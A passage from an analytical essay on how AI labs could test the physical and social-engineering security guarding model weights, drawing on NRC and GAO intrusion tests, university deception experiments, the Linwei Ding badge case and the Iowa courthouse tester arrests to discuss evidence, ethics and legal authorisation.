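In early April, the commissioners approved the new treatment of results and the larger role for plants, and went further than the staff had proposed. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) directs the agency to stop running exercises after the three-year cycle that ends in 2028, and only observe one that each plant runs itself. The agency also plans to move away from providing the attackers and the laser equipment. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, the wider set of changes will roughly halve the resources spent on security inspections.

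In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman compares the planned exercises to professional wrestling and argues that they would breach the law on conflicts of interest. The wrestling comparison goes too far, since an observer with authority over the plant can still object to a staged exercise. But his objection about independence is strong, given that the guard company at Y-12 helped to plan its own exercises. Outsiders will probably also get no new figures on how often mock attackers beat a nuclear plant's guards. The NRC staff noted that the annual report to Congress would need a new format, because nobody would formally decide how an exercise had turned out.

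### Break-ins at data centres

Commercial data centres resemble a lab's server halls more closely than any of these buildings, but there is much less public information about them. The Chicago data centre robbery in RAND's catalogue happened in 2007, a few years before the AICPA introduced SOC 2 reports, so it cannot show how well a modern certificate predicts a burglary. Earlier break-ins at the same site suggest that the operator had been slow to fix its weaknesses. Operators have little reason to publicise burglaries, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that burglaries are rare.

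### How much carries over to AI labs

The published results differ enormously:

| Test | Tester | Attempts | Defenders failed | Guards knew the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb parts, federal buildings, 2009 | GAO | 10 | 10 (100%) | No |
| Guns, knives and fake bombs, federal buildings, 2009 | FPS | 53 | 35 (66%) | No |
| Small weapons, federal buildings, 2025 report | GAO | 27 | 13 (48%) | No |
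| Knife, VA medical facilities, 2025 | GAO | 30 | 30 (100%) | No |
| Closed areas, VA medical facilities, 2025 | GAO | 16 | 8 (50%) | No |
| Armed attack, nuclear sites, 2025 | NRC | 33 | 2 (6%) | Yes |

Regular testing may partly explain the nuclear plants' low failure rate, but the plants also have trained armed guards, very few visitors and advance notice of the test date, and nobody has separated these effects.

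None of these percentages is a reasonable estimate for an AI lab. GAO usually tests a guard force because somebody in Congress is already worried about it, and auditors and journalists report failures more prominently than passes. Companies that test their own buildings seldom publish the results. Records of real intrusions have the opposite bias, because they leave out the intruders nobody noticed.

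The guards in most of these tests also had a different job from guards at a lab. They were searching bags for forbidden objects while thousands of people came and went, and VA hospitals have to stay open to strangers. A research lab can turn away anyone without an appointment, so its reception desk should do better. VA's closed areas are more like a lab, and there the locks stopped more investigators than the staff did. A lab's locks might still fail the way those on the toilets did in 2009, when an employee opened the door for someone who asked.

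The failure to act on alarms probably carries over best to AI labs, because it happened in such different places. At Y-12 an officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. At a VA facility a metal detector sounded and nobody stopped the person who set it off. In the FPS test two detectors in a row reacted to the knife, and the guard let the tester in anyway. Guards who hear many false alarms and have never met an intruder tend to assume the next alarm is false, and a lab's guards are likely to be in that position. A security manager could also discover this failure by setting off an alarm and timing the guards' response.

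Organisations also leave known faults unfixed for a long time. Y-12's broken camera, the recommendations VA had not decided on and FPS's untrained guards were all on record before anyone tested the sites. AI labs also have lists of known faults, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it still had to resolve exceptions and bypasses to its controls. A lab could tell outsiders how many open physical security faults it has, and how old the oldest is, without revealing where they are. In July 2012, Y-12 would have had to report that a critical camera had been broken since about January.

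## What do tests that deceive staff tell us?

GAO's investigators got into locked restrooms in 2009 by asking employees to open them. University researchers have deceived people, mostly their own colleagues, to measure how often they help a stranger in this way. Their studies had far more subjects than a commercial intrusion test. In some, they also treated two groups differently, which shows what made the deception more or less likely to work.

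### Thirty borrowed laptops

Trajce Dimkov, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, lent laptops to thirty randomly selected staff members, supposedly for a user survey. He asked them to keep the laptops chained to their desks, set a password, and lock their offices when they left. Then he asked students to steal the laptops. *Stealing for science* (2012), the university's summary of the research, reports that the students made sixty attempts and succeeded in thirty.

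Some staff had forgotten to lock the door. In other cases the students posed as technicians, or persuaded a cleaner or caretaker to open the door by telling them a story. Some said they had left their own laptop in a supervisor's office and urgently needed it for an assignment.

With sixty attempts, the true success rate for these students was probably between about 37 and 63 per cent. The result looks worse if we count laptops, because the students could try again after a failure and, assuming they never stole the same machine twice, eventually got all thirty.

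The cleaners and caretakers had not borrowed a laptop and had no instructions about one, so a member of staff could follow every rule and still lose the laptop to a student who told a caretaker a convincing story. At an AI lab in a rented building, the cleaners may work for the landlord and never attend the lab's security training. A test that covers only the lab's own employees therefore leaves out some of the people who can open its doors.

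A campus is an easy place to steal from, however. Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2010), in *Laptop theft*, call universities and hospitals open organisations, where hundreds of outsiders wander about every day. A student who goes unnoticed in a university corridor should attract attention on a lab's research floor. To keep anyone from ending up in jail, the university had also told its security staff about the experiment, which therefore could not measure how guards would normally respond.

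Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel combined tests of this kind with records of real laptop thefts at two universities. They concluded that cameras and access control played a limited role and that employees' awareness did most to stop theft. Dimkov (2012), in *Alignment of Organizational Security Policies*, drew on two years of theft logs and more than thirty tests. The conclusion about staff is convincing, but the one about cameras is less so, because theft logs leave out thieves whom cameras deterred. Access control should also do more in a building that can turn strangers away.

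### Keys, software and personal details

A later Twente researcher, Jan-Willem Bullée, also experimented on colleagues. *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, describes how 31 people visited the offices of 118 employees and, following a script, asked them to hand over their office keys. The researchers had warned a randomly chosen half of the employees about this kind of approach. *Telephone-Based Social Engineering Attacks*, by Bullée and colleagues, describes the warning as a leaflet combined with a subtle reminder.

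*Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's summary for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reports that 59 per cent of employees who had received no warning handed over their keys, compared with 37 per cent of those who had. With about sixty people in each group, the true reduction from the warning could have been anywhere from about 4 to 40 percentage points. In the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), Bullée said that people often handed over the whole bunch, including their home and car keys.

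A strength of this experiment is that it used 31 visitors, so no single visitor could affect the average much. A commercial team sends two or three people, and its result may depend on whether one of them happens to be charming.

In the telephone experiment, the caller tried to get employees to install software. The warning helped here too, cutting the share who complied from 40 per cent to 17. But Bullée found that the improvement disappeared when more time passed between the warning and the attack. So a lab that trains its reception staff a few days before the testers arrive will probably get a better result than if the testers came a few months after the training. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing when the last training session took place.

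Bullée also sent almost 600 employees a phishing email (a fraudulent message meant to extract information or access) asking for personal details. Half the emails opened with a generic greeting and half used the recipient's name. The generic version got a response from 19.3 per cent of recipients and the personal one from 28.9 per cent, so adding a name raised the response rate by half.

According to CREST, neither gender nor age by itself made a difference in any of the three experiments. Length of service did matter in the email experiment, where young employees with only a few years at the university were the most vulnerable. This is a concern for AI labs because they have many recent recruits.

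### Drives in the car park

Professional testers boast that they can get into any company by leaving infected USB drives outside it. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested this claim by dropping 297 drives around a large university campus (*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, 2016).

The researchers estimated the success rate at between 45 and 98 per cent. The range is wide, presumably because they could not see what became of every drive. But one of them, Elie Bursztein, reports in *Concerns about usb security are real* (2016) that people picked up 48 per cent of the drives, plugged them in and opened files on them. Somebody connected the first drive less than six minutes after the researchers left it.

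Making a drive look more interesting did not raise the success rate. Tischer and colleagues found that people mostly connected the drives because they wanted to find the owner. The Twente staff who gave away their keys and the caretakers were probably trying to help too. This is hard to fix with training, because a lab wants its employees to help each other, and new colleagues look much like strangers. Giving people an easy way to help, such as a desk for lost property or a number to call for a locked-out colleague, may work better than telling them to be suspicious.

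### How well do the old rates hold up?

All of these rates come from universities and were published between 2010 and 2017. The rates for keys and doors are probably the least outdated, because they depend on manners and locks, which change slowly. They may still be too high for an AI lab, whose staff have more reason to expect thieves.

The email rates are harder to apply today. Bullée counted a message as personal if it included the recipient's name. Language models can now write a separate message for each recipient that mentions a current project or a real colleague, so a lab should treat 28.9 per cent as the rate for a fairly crude attempt. However, email filters and employees' habits may have improved, which would lower the rate. The telephone rate is also hard to apply, because the staff Bullée tested heard an unfamiliar voice, and a caller who used software to imitate a manager would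 presumably do better.

The figure for USB drives is probably the least useful today. People now share files online, so they see drives on the ground less often, and a lab can stop its computers from reading unknown drives, which is sensible whatever the current rate is.

A lab could run the key experiment on its own staff in a week, and the result would be more informative about that lab than any of the older figures.

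### Why a success rate is a poor score

Companies that test their staff with phishing emails often report the share who responded. For a lab defending one very valuable asset, a fall in that share can be misleading, because an attacker may need only one response. Suppose a lab of 200 people cuts the rate from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. If an attacker writes to all 200, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one responds is still 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. To bring that chance below a half, the lab would have to cut the rate to about one person in 290.

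No training programme is likely to achieve that, so the lab has to make sure that one mistake is not enough for an attacker to succeed. This is the purpose of Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. If an attacker had to deceive two particular people, each with a 20 per cent chance of being fooled, the combined chance would be 4 per cent if they decided independently. The real figure would be higher, because the second person receives the request from a trusted colleague and may approve it out of habit. A useful deception test would therefore target the approver and measure how often they approve a plausible but wrong request.

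The rate also depends on the story, which the lab usually picks. On Bullée's figures, a lab could lower its reported rate by a third by leaving the recipients' names out of next year's test email, even though its staff would be no harder to deceive. Two rates are comparable only if someone has graded how convincing each message was, and the grader should not work for the team whose performance the rate measures. An easier approach is to send the same message to new recruits each year, which at least keeps the difficulty constant until recruits start hearing about the story beforehand.

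Reporting is the other half of the result, and a success rate leaves it out. Suppose an intruder goes from office to office asking for a key. Each person hands one over with probability *p*, refuses and reports the intruder at once with probability *q*, or refuses and does nothing. People in the last group only cost the intruder time, so the outcome depends on which of the other two the intruder meets first:

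chance of getting a key before the first report = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

We can put Bullée's two rates for *p* into this formula, with invented figures for *q*:

| Hand over a key | Refuse and report at once | Chance of a key before the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 10% | 86% |
| 37% | 10% | 79% |
| 59% | 30% | 66% |
| 37% | 30% | 55% |

If only one person in ten reports the attempt, a warning as effective as Bullée's lowers the intruder's chance of success only from 86 to 79 per cent. Raising the share who report from 10 to 30 per cent helps much more, even if just as many people give away their keys. The formula overstates the lab's security, because guards need time to arrive after a report, and an intruder who stops after one attempt may never meet anyone who would report it.

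An attacker who writes to everybody at once is more likely to be reported. If 3 per cent of recipients report a suspicious message, then at least one of 200 recipients will almost certainly report it. The outcome then depends on whether the security team receives the report and acts on it before the attacker uses what the first victim gave away. Someone connected the first USB drive to a computer in less than six minutes, so a report the next morning would be too late.

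A test that deceives staff should record at least when the first person complied, when someone first reported it, and when the security team acted on the report. The person who complied may also report it ten minutes later. That is a good outcome for the lab, but a simple rate of how often staff complied counts it as a failure.

### The badge that stayed in California

A test that lasts a day or a week would miss some deceptions. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files concerned chips and data centre software, not model weights. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he copied the material into a notes application on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which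 helped him avoid immediate detection.

The indictment also describes Google's physical security. Guards patrolled the campus and cameras covered most building entrances. Employees had to scan a badge to get in, some floors were open only to certain badges, and guests had to register in advance and stay with an escort. Google combined badge records and network logs in a database. If an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the system would raise an "Impossible Location Signal" and alert the security team. Prosecutors in a trade secrets case have to show that the owner took reasonable care of the secrets. That gave them a reason to describe these measures favourably, but the measures would still have satisfied an auditor.

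In late 2023 Ding was in China, pitching his own start-up to investors. On 4, 6 and 8 December, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building in the US so he would appear to be working from the office. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), prosecutors said the person was a former intern.

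Google had already noticed that Ding had uploaded more files on 2 December while in China. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. That day, the door records listed him as being in California. On about 29 December, after learning that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as a chief executive, Google's investigators watched the camera footage and discovered the scans. They then searched his network history and found the uploads from the previous year.

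An intrusion test of that building would have shown how guards and receptionists treat a stranger, but the person who scanned Ding's badge was a real employee, and the badge was real. Ding already had permission to see the secrets, so the scans served only to hide where he was. The badge log recorded three ordinary entries. Google's location signal depended on the same log, and it could catch Ding only if he also connected from China around the time of a scan.

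A lab can look for lent badges before a thief uses one. Its security team could compare a random sample of each month's badge entries with the camera footage to see whether the right person came in. It could also ask a few volunteers to swap badges for a week and record whether anybody notices. Both checks are more like audits than break-ins, and either would produce a number that the lab could safely publish.

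The US Department of Justice announced in January 2026 that a jury had convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stood (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

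### Getting hired instead of getting in

An attacker can also apply for a job, perhaps under a false identity. If the lab hires them, its staff issue them a badge and laptop, and receptionists are right to let them in. A tester who tries the front door learns nothing about this route, because the deception happens earlier, in interviews and reference checks.

A realistic test would require someone to apply under an invented identity and go through the whole hiring process, with only one or two senior people aware of it. That would take months, waste interviewers' time, and possibly deprive a genuine candidate of the job. A tabletop exercise is an easier start. The lab can take its last twenty recruits and ask, for each, who confirmed that the person who turned up for work was the person they had interviewed, and what document they relied on. If nobody can answer for three of them, the lab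 has found a weakness without deceiving anyone. Auditors also review background checks, but they normally confirm only that a check took place, not that it would have caught a careful impostor.

### Deceiving people who have done nothing wrong

Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010) warn in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* that badly run tests can upset employees, violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation, and may lead to lawsuits and lost productivity. They propose two ways of running a test that aim to reduce its effect on staff, and tried them in real tests over two years.

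Consent is difficult because employees who agree to a particular deception will expect it. Psychology experiments at universities have the same problem. Ethics committees there generally accept deception only when the study would not work without it and the risk is low, and they expect researchers to explain everything to the subjects afterwards. A company has no such committee unless it sets one up, and its employees cannot easily refuse to take part.

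General notice is a reasonable compromise. The lab tells all staff, when they join and once a year after that, that testers may try to deceive them and what will happen to the results. Bullée found that the effect of a warning wears off, which is a problem for training but means that a notice given in spring will probably have little influence on how a receptionist behaves during a test in November.

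The lab also has to decide which stories the testers may tell. Archibald and Renaud (2019), in *Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting*, collected deception techniques from academic research, the hacker community, industry recommendations and official advice, then used a list of ethical principles to rule out the unacceptable ones. A lab might forbid testers to pretend that an employee's child is in hospital, for example, or to offer a bonus that doesn't exist, though a real attacker might use either. So if staff resist an ethical test, the lab has learned only that they can resist the milder deceptions a thief might try. These limits are worthwhile, but the test report should list the stories that the rules excluded, along with any doors the testers didn't try.

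Testers can also limit the harm by stopping early. In the experiment with the keys, the testers had their result as soon as an employee held out the bunch, so nobody needed to leave with the employee's house keys. Dimkov's testers took laptops that the university had lent for the purpose, which spared the victims the loss of their own work, although a member of staff who found the laptop missing would still have been upset until somebody explained.

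Blaming staff who were deceived does the most lasting damage. If a lab disciplines the receptionist who let a tester in, colleagues will learn to keep quiet about their own mistakes, and the lab will lose the early reports it depends on. Leaving names out of the report protects the receptionist less than it seems to, because everybody knows who was on the desk. It is better for the testers to speak to the person the same day, explain what happened and mention that 59 per cent of unwarned university staff gave a stranger their keys. The report can then concentrate on the support the receptionist had, including whether there was anybody to call.

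Recording these conversations would help settle disputes about what the tester said, but the employees would not have consented, and some places restrict such recordings by law.

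## Who can lawfully authorise a break-in at an AI lab?

The legal difference between a tester and a burglar is mostly permission, so a lab that orders an intrusion test needs to know whose permission counts. In the best-documented dispute about this, a sheriff had two testers arrested at a county courthouse in Iowa in 2019, although they were carrying a signed letter from the people who had hired them.

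### The Iowa courthouse

The State Court Administration, which runs Iowa's state courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences in 2015 and again in 2019. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the 2019 contract was worth $75,000 and that the administration's head of information technology signed it. Under the contract, Coalfire would try to collect physical documents at the Judicial Branch Building and the Polk County Courthouse, both in Des Moines, and at the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel.

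In the documents SecureWorld (2019) obtained, the rules of engagement allowed a physical assessment that "can be during the day and evening", in which testers could talk their way into areas and use "limited physical bypass". A separate authorisation form ruled out "alarm subversion" and forcing doors open. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, points out in Dark Reading's *Pen Test Arrest* that the client had also answered yes when asked whether it authorised lockpicking.

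The fullest account of the night in Adel is the testers' court filing, *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026). It presents their side of the case, but relies heavily on police body-camera footage.

Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn had already got into the Judicial Branch Building and left a business card there, and a court employee congratulated them the next morning. Shortly after midnight on 11 September they reached the courthouse in Adel and found a door unlocked. They shut it, opened it again with a simple tool and set off the alarm, then stayed to see how the police would respond.

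Six officers came. The testers handed over their driving licences and the letter, and a sergeant phoned one of the three court employees who had signed it. The employee said the letter covered the situation, and at 12.54 a deputy told the two men they could leave. Two minutes later, while they were still answering the officers' questions, the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He told them that the building belonged to the county, not the courts, and in less than a minute asked an officer to take them in.

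The sheriff's office accused the men of third-degree burglary and possessing burglary tools, and held them for about 20 hours. A magistrate raised their bond from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said in an affidavit that nobody had told her who had hired them, and that if she had known, she would have considered releasing them without bond.

The court administration at first said that it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, and apologised to the county. A week after the arrests, it released the documents, and both it and Coalfire said they had interpreted the agreement differently. The state's chief justice, Mark Cady, apologised to a committee of state senators, and the Iowa Supreme Court commissioned the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels to investigate, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *Iowa Supreme Court Hires Law Firm for Independent Investigation*.

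The Associated Press (2019) reported that October that the investigators found ambiguous contract language and poor supervision, but no deception or ill intent by the administrators or Coalfire. The investigators concluded that the greatest problem was a failure to consider the effect on the counties, which provide security for their courthouses.

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October 2019. They dropped them on 30 January 2020 (KrebsOnSecurity, *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security*, 2020). The two men then sued the county and the sheriff for negligence, false arrest and defamation (KCCI, *Two men sue Dallas County sheriff for negligence, false arrest, defamation*). According to their lawyer, the case ended on 21 January 2026 with an agreement to pay them $600,000 (Diaz, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*,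 2026).

### Who controlled the building?

No court ever decided whether the state courts could authorise entry to a county building. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against De Mercurio and Wynn before trial, and their lawsuit ended in a settlement with Dallas County. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but it cannot do that because it ended the lawsuit without a ruling.

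The county had a reasonable argument. Iowa's counties own and protect their courthouses and provide space in them for the state-run courts, as the Associated Press (2019) explained in its report on the senate hearing. The senator who chaired the committee said the courts could not authorise anyone to break into buildings they neither own nor guard. Leonard went further and insisted that only he could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

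The courts also had an argument that they could authorise the break-in. In their filing, DeMercurio and Wynn describe a courthouse security committee chaired by a judge and a state supreme court order banning weapons in courthouses across Iowa. Leonard himself agreed that the judicial branch was a "rent-free tenant". The county's own weapons policy, Dallas County (2020), describes a security plan that the county maintains by order of the judicial district.

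The investigators thought the courts probably had authority over the security of the areas they oversaw, but found it unclear whether this authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. To reach any of those rooms from the street, the testers had to pass through parts of the building where the courts' authority was unclear.

This suggests that permission to enter a place during an intrusion test has to come from somebody with the power to keep people out of it. A tenant can invite a friend into their own flat, but not into the flat next door. Control is often divided between an owner, an occupier and whoever guards the place, so a cautious client gets written consent from each of them for every step of the adversary path. If any consent is missing, the next step can be a trespass.

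Honest testers have some protection even when the chain of authorisation has a gap. De Mercurio says in the Dark Reading interview that burglary requires an intent to commit a further crime, which he and Wynn plainly lacked. But testers have to make that defence in court, months after they have spent a night in jail. McAndrew (2019) said in *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement* that their arrest was the first time in hundreds of engagements that a letter and a call to the client had not led to immediate release. He had an interest in saying so, but the case would hardly have drawn so much attention if such arrests were common.

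### Rented floors, lobbies and homes

The invented lab from earlier sections rents one floor of a shared office building. As the tenant, it can normally let testers onto its own floor, but its lease may restrict what they do there, for example by forbidding anyone to tamper with locks that the landlord owns.

The lobby belongs to the landlord, who also employs or hires the guards and cleaners. Members of the public may be free to walk in, but not to slip past the turnstiles. The lab therefore needs the landlord's written consent, and somebody senior at the guard company should know about the test. If the landlord refuses, the test has to start at the lab's own front door. The lab also can't authorise its testers to enter another tenant's floor, even if a shared staircase makes that the easiest route.

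A lab cannot authorise a break-in at an employee's home, although RAND lists homes among the places where thieves may reach staff devices. Only the people who live there can consent, including any partner or housemate who has never signed anything with the lab, and an employment contract doesn't replace that consent. A lab could ask for volunteers, but people who expect a break-in will behave differently from those who don't. It is better to assume that the burglary has succeeded, give the testers a company laptop, and see how far they get with it. That test needs consent only from the lab and perhaps a few suppliers.

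### Data centres that belong to someone else

Consent matters most at the data centres that hold the model weights, and it has to come from the most parties there. A lab that rents computing from a cloud company usually has a right to use the machines but not to enter the room they are in, so it needs the cloud company's consent for a test. The cloud company's landlord and guard firm may have to consent as well.

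Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud let customers attack their own systems without asking first, within limits. Under the 2025 terms, AWS listed the services that customers could test without approval and banned methods such as flooding a service with traffic. Microsoft banned customers from touching other customers' data and from using phishing or other social engineering on Microsoft employees. Google required customers to follow its ordinary terms and keep tests within their own projects. The companies revise these terms, so a lab should check the current versions before each test.

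These permissions cover software that the customer runs, and none of them lets a customer send somebody to test a data centre's physical security. AWS's rules for outside security researchers exclude physical attacks on its offices, data centres and employees, and Google has told such researchers not to try to sneak into its offices. A lab that signed a letter authorising testers to enter an AWS server hall would be in the same position as the Iowa courts, or a weaker one, because the courts had offices in the building.

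The cloud companies have good reasons for not letting customers send intruders. Other customers' machines share the halls, and those customers have not agreed to let a stranger near them. If thousands of customers could each send an intruder, guards would get used to hearing that an intruder was only a tester, and a real thief could more easily pass as one.

A lab that uses another company's data centre may publicly claim that its weights are safe from physical theft without having the power to order a test of that claim. The lab's SOC 2 report has a similar gap when it is prepared using the carve-out method, which excludes the provider's controls. The provider can test its own halls, and very likely does, but it decides which results to share.

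A lab can try to solve this in its contract with the provider. It could ask for intrusion tests of the halls it uses, carried out by testers it finds acceptable and watched by one of its own staff. Some financial regulators similarly expect banks' suppliers to join the attack exercises that the regulators supervise. The provider would refuse such a request from a small customer but might agree to one from a customer that spends billions of dollars a year. It would probably insist on keeping the report confidential.

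A lab that rents a locked cage in another company's data centre can usually authorise a test of the cage but not of the corridor outside. Authorisation is simplest for a lab that owns its data centres. Anthropic, which is building its own, will be able to authorise tests there without asking a cloud company, although contractors and utility companies may still control parts of a site.

### What the lab's consent cannot make legal

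A lab can waive its own objections to a trick, but some laws protect other people.

Posing as a police officer is the clearest example of something a lab cannot authorise. Under US federal law, anyone who pretends to be a federal officer and acts as one, or uses the pretence to obtain a document or anything of value, can go to prison for up to three years. Many states have laws covering their own police, and in England and Wales it is an offence to impersonate a police officer with intent to deceive. These laws protect public trust in real officers, so the lab's permission is no defence. Testers generally pose as private workers, such as couriers or technicians, and even then should avoid using a real company's name without its agreement.

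Testers may also need consent to record conversations. In California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, it is a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. A chat at a busy reception desk may not count as confidential, because the speakers could expect others to overhear, but a talk in a closed office probably would. A tester can write notes immediately afterwards instead, though these are less reliable. DeMercurio regrets not recording the two-hour call in which he and Wynn say the client approved their plans, and he advises testers to record all such calls (Higgins (2020), *Physical penetration testers share their experience of 'a job gone wrong'*). His home state, Washington, and Wynn's, Florida, also require everyone's consent, but on a planning call the tester can ask the client for it.

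In the UK and the EU, data protection law also applies to the notes and photographs from a test. Employers can rarely rely on employees' consent, because staff may not feel free to refuse, so they normally have to show a legitimate interest in the test that outweighs the intrusion on staff. They should assess the privacy risks beforehand, collect as little personal data as possible and delete names early. The UK regulator expects secret monitoring of workers to be exceptional. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect, may have a legal right to a say before the employer uses technical equipment to monitor staff. The general notice discussed earlier helps with all of these requirements.

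Armed guards raise a different problem, because somebody could die. One Iowa senator complained that the courthouse tests had put both the officers and the testers at risk. McAndrew replied that no officer had drawn a weapon, but an officer could in another test. Where guards carry guns, a supervisor who knows about the test should sit in the control room with the power to stop it, and the testers should avoid anything that looks like an attack, such as running or hiding.

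Insurance problems have stopped many planned tests. Liability policies often exclude deliberate or criminal acts, and an insurer might argue that a break-in is both. The lab and the testing firm should each get their insurer to confirm in writing that it covers the planned acts, including an injury to a guard who chases the testers. The policies should also cover the testers personally. In Iowa the two testers were charged but Coalfire was not, and DeMercurio told Higgins that the company's legal team had suggested leaving the men to sort it out themselves. McAndrew overruled the lawyers, and Coalfire posted the bond.

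### Rules of engagement, clause by clause

Most of the clauses in a sound set of rules answer something that went wrong in Iowa.

1. Authority. The document names every organisation that owns, occupies or guards part of the route, and somebody entitled to commit each one signs it. After the arrests, Iowa's chief justice ordered that a lawyer review every testing contract and that the court administrator approve each one personally, with input from sheriffs.
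2. Places. Addresses are not enough in a shared building. The rules should mark the permitted floors and doors on a plan and list the areas that are out of bounds.
3. Times. These need dates, hours and the local time zone. One section of the Iowa rules limited testing to between 6 am and 6 pm Mountain time, while another allowed physical tests in the evening. Iowa is on Central time.
4. Methods. Each permitted or forbidden act needs a plain description. By the testers' own account to Higgins, they typed the default code and some easily guessed ones into the courthouse alarm. Leonard later said they had tried to turn the alarm off, while DeMercurio denied subverting it. "Alarm subversion" could reasonably cover guessing a code or exclude it, and one more sentence in the form would have settled the matter.
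5. People and stories. The rules state whom the testers may deceive, which pretexts they may use, and what happens to the names of staff who fall for them.
6. Objects. Testers list everything they may photograph, take away or leave behind. Coalfire's team had connected a device to the network at the Polk County Courthouse, and officials there learned of it only after the arrests in Adel.
7. Stopping. The testers identify themselves at once if police arrive, a weapon appears or somebody becomes distressed, and they don't resume until the coordinator agrees.
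8. Contacts. At least two people with authority answer the phone throughout the test, and one of them can reach the site quickly. Leonard testified that he disbelieved the court employee because he wouldn't come to the jail. The employee denies that anyone asked him to.
9. Costs. The contract settles who pays for damage, lawyers and bail, and extends that protection to each tester by name.

The authorisation letter is much shorter, because a guard or police officer has to understand it within a minute in the middle of the night. It gives the testers' names and photographs, the address, the dates on which it is valid, and one sentence on what they may do. Both the lab and the building's owner sign it. It includes instructions to confirm it by phone and to treat the bearers as intruders if nobody can confirm it. It should not contain the test plan, which would help a thief who found the letter.

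A thief can also forge a letter. De Mercurio says in the Dark Reading interview that the officers in Adel checked the testers' letter by calling the contacts listed in it, but a forger could list an accomplice's number. Leonard's office could have checked whether the signatories were state employees and did not, although according to the testers' filing he never raised that doubt on camera that night. It would be better for a lab's guards to call a number they already have, such as the company's security desk. Testers can check this by presenting their letter and seeing whether the guard makes that call. A guard who accepts the letter without calling has failed the test, even if everything in it is true.

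### What each restriction costs as evidence

Every limit in the rules removes something that the result could otherwise have shown. Most of the limits are still worth accepting.

| Restriction | Usual reason | What the result no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared lobby excluded | Landlord has not agreed | Whether turnstiles and lobby guards stop strangers |
| Provider's halls excluded | Lab has no power to agree | Whether an intruder could reach the machines that hold the weights |
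| Office hours only | Safety and cost | How the building is protected at night and at weekends |
| Guards warned | Fear of an armed confrontation | Whether guards notice an intruder they don't expect |
| Police warned | Same | Whether the police would come, and how fast |
| No forced doors | Damage | How long a door would delay a thief with tools |
| No posing as police | Criminal law | Whether staff would check an officer's identity |

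The size of the loss depends on the site. If a lab permits tests only from 8 am to 6 pm on weekdays, they cover 50 of the 168 hours in a week and give no direct evidence about the other 70 per cent. In the three-barrier example, guards respond more slowly at night because they have to fetch a key. An office-hours test would support the 80 per cent chance of interruption but miss the drop to 50 per cent at night, when an intruder who knew about the key would come.

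Warning the guards can be worse, because it may remove nearly all the value of a good result. In the earlier example, a failed attempt lowered the suspicion that a site was weak from 30 per cent to 12.5. Suppose a warning makes the guards more alert, so that the same testers get into only 20 per cent of weak sites instead of 70, and 5 per cent of strong ones instead of 10. A failed attempt then lowers the suspicion only to about 27 per cent. These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect isn't in doubt, because a weak site with alert guards looks much like a strong one. If the testers get in despite the warning, though, the lab has learned something serious.

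A restriction can also make a site look less secure than it is. If the first barrier in the three-barrier example is the landlord's lobby, and the landlord refuses consent, the testers start at the second barrier. Only the sensor at that barrier can then raise an alarm in time, so guards would interrupt 60 per cent of attempts instead of 80. A lab that publishes the result should explain that a real thief would first have to get through the lobby.

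Some of the lost evidence is easy to recover. Guards can know that a test will happen in the next six months without knowing the day. The lab can ask the landlord to test the lobby separately and share the result.

Iowa's courts chose the most restrictive course. The chief justice's order of October 2019 prohibited testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours, and required administrators to confer with local officials about tests. The reaction was understandable after an embarrassing month, and the requirement to confer with local officials was overdue. But the testers had found the door in Adel unlocked around midnight, and Wynn told Higgins that alarms at three other buildings had not called the police. The order stopped testers from checking for unlocked doors at night.

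## Which parts of a claim can no intrusion test reach?

Iowa's courts chose to give up night-time tests, but some evidence is out of reach under any rules of engagement, because no tester can lawfully do what the attacker would do or because the attack would take years. Sometimes the promise itself doesn't make clear which attackers a test should imitate, as was the case with Anthropic's ASL-3 promise to be highly protected against most attackers.

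### Is a cloud company's technician an insider?

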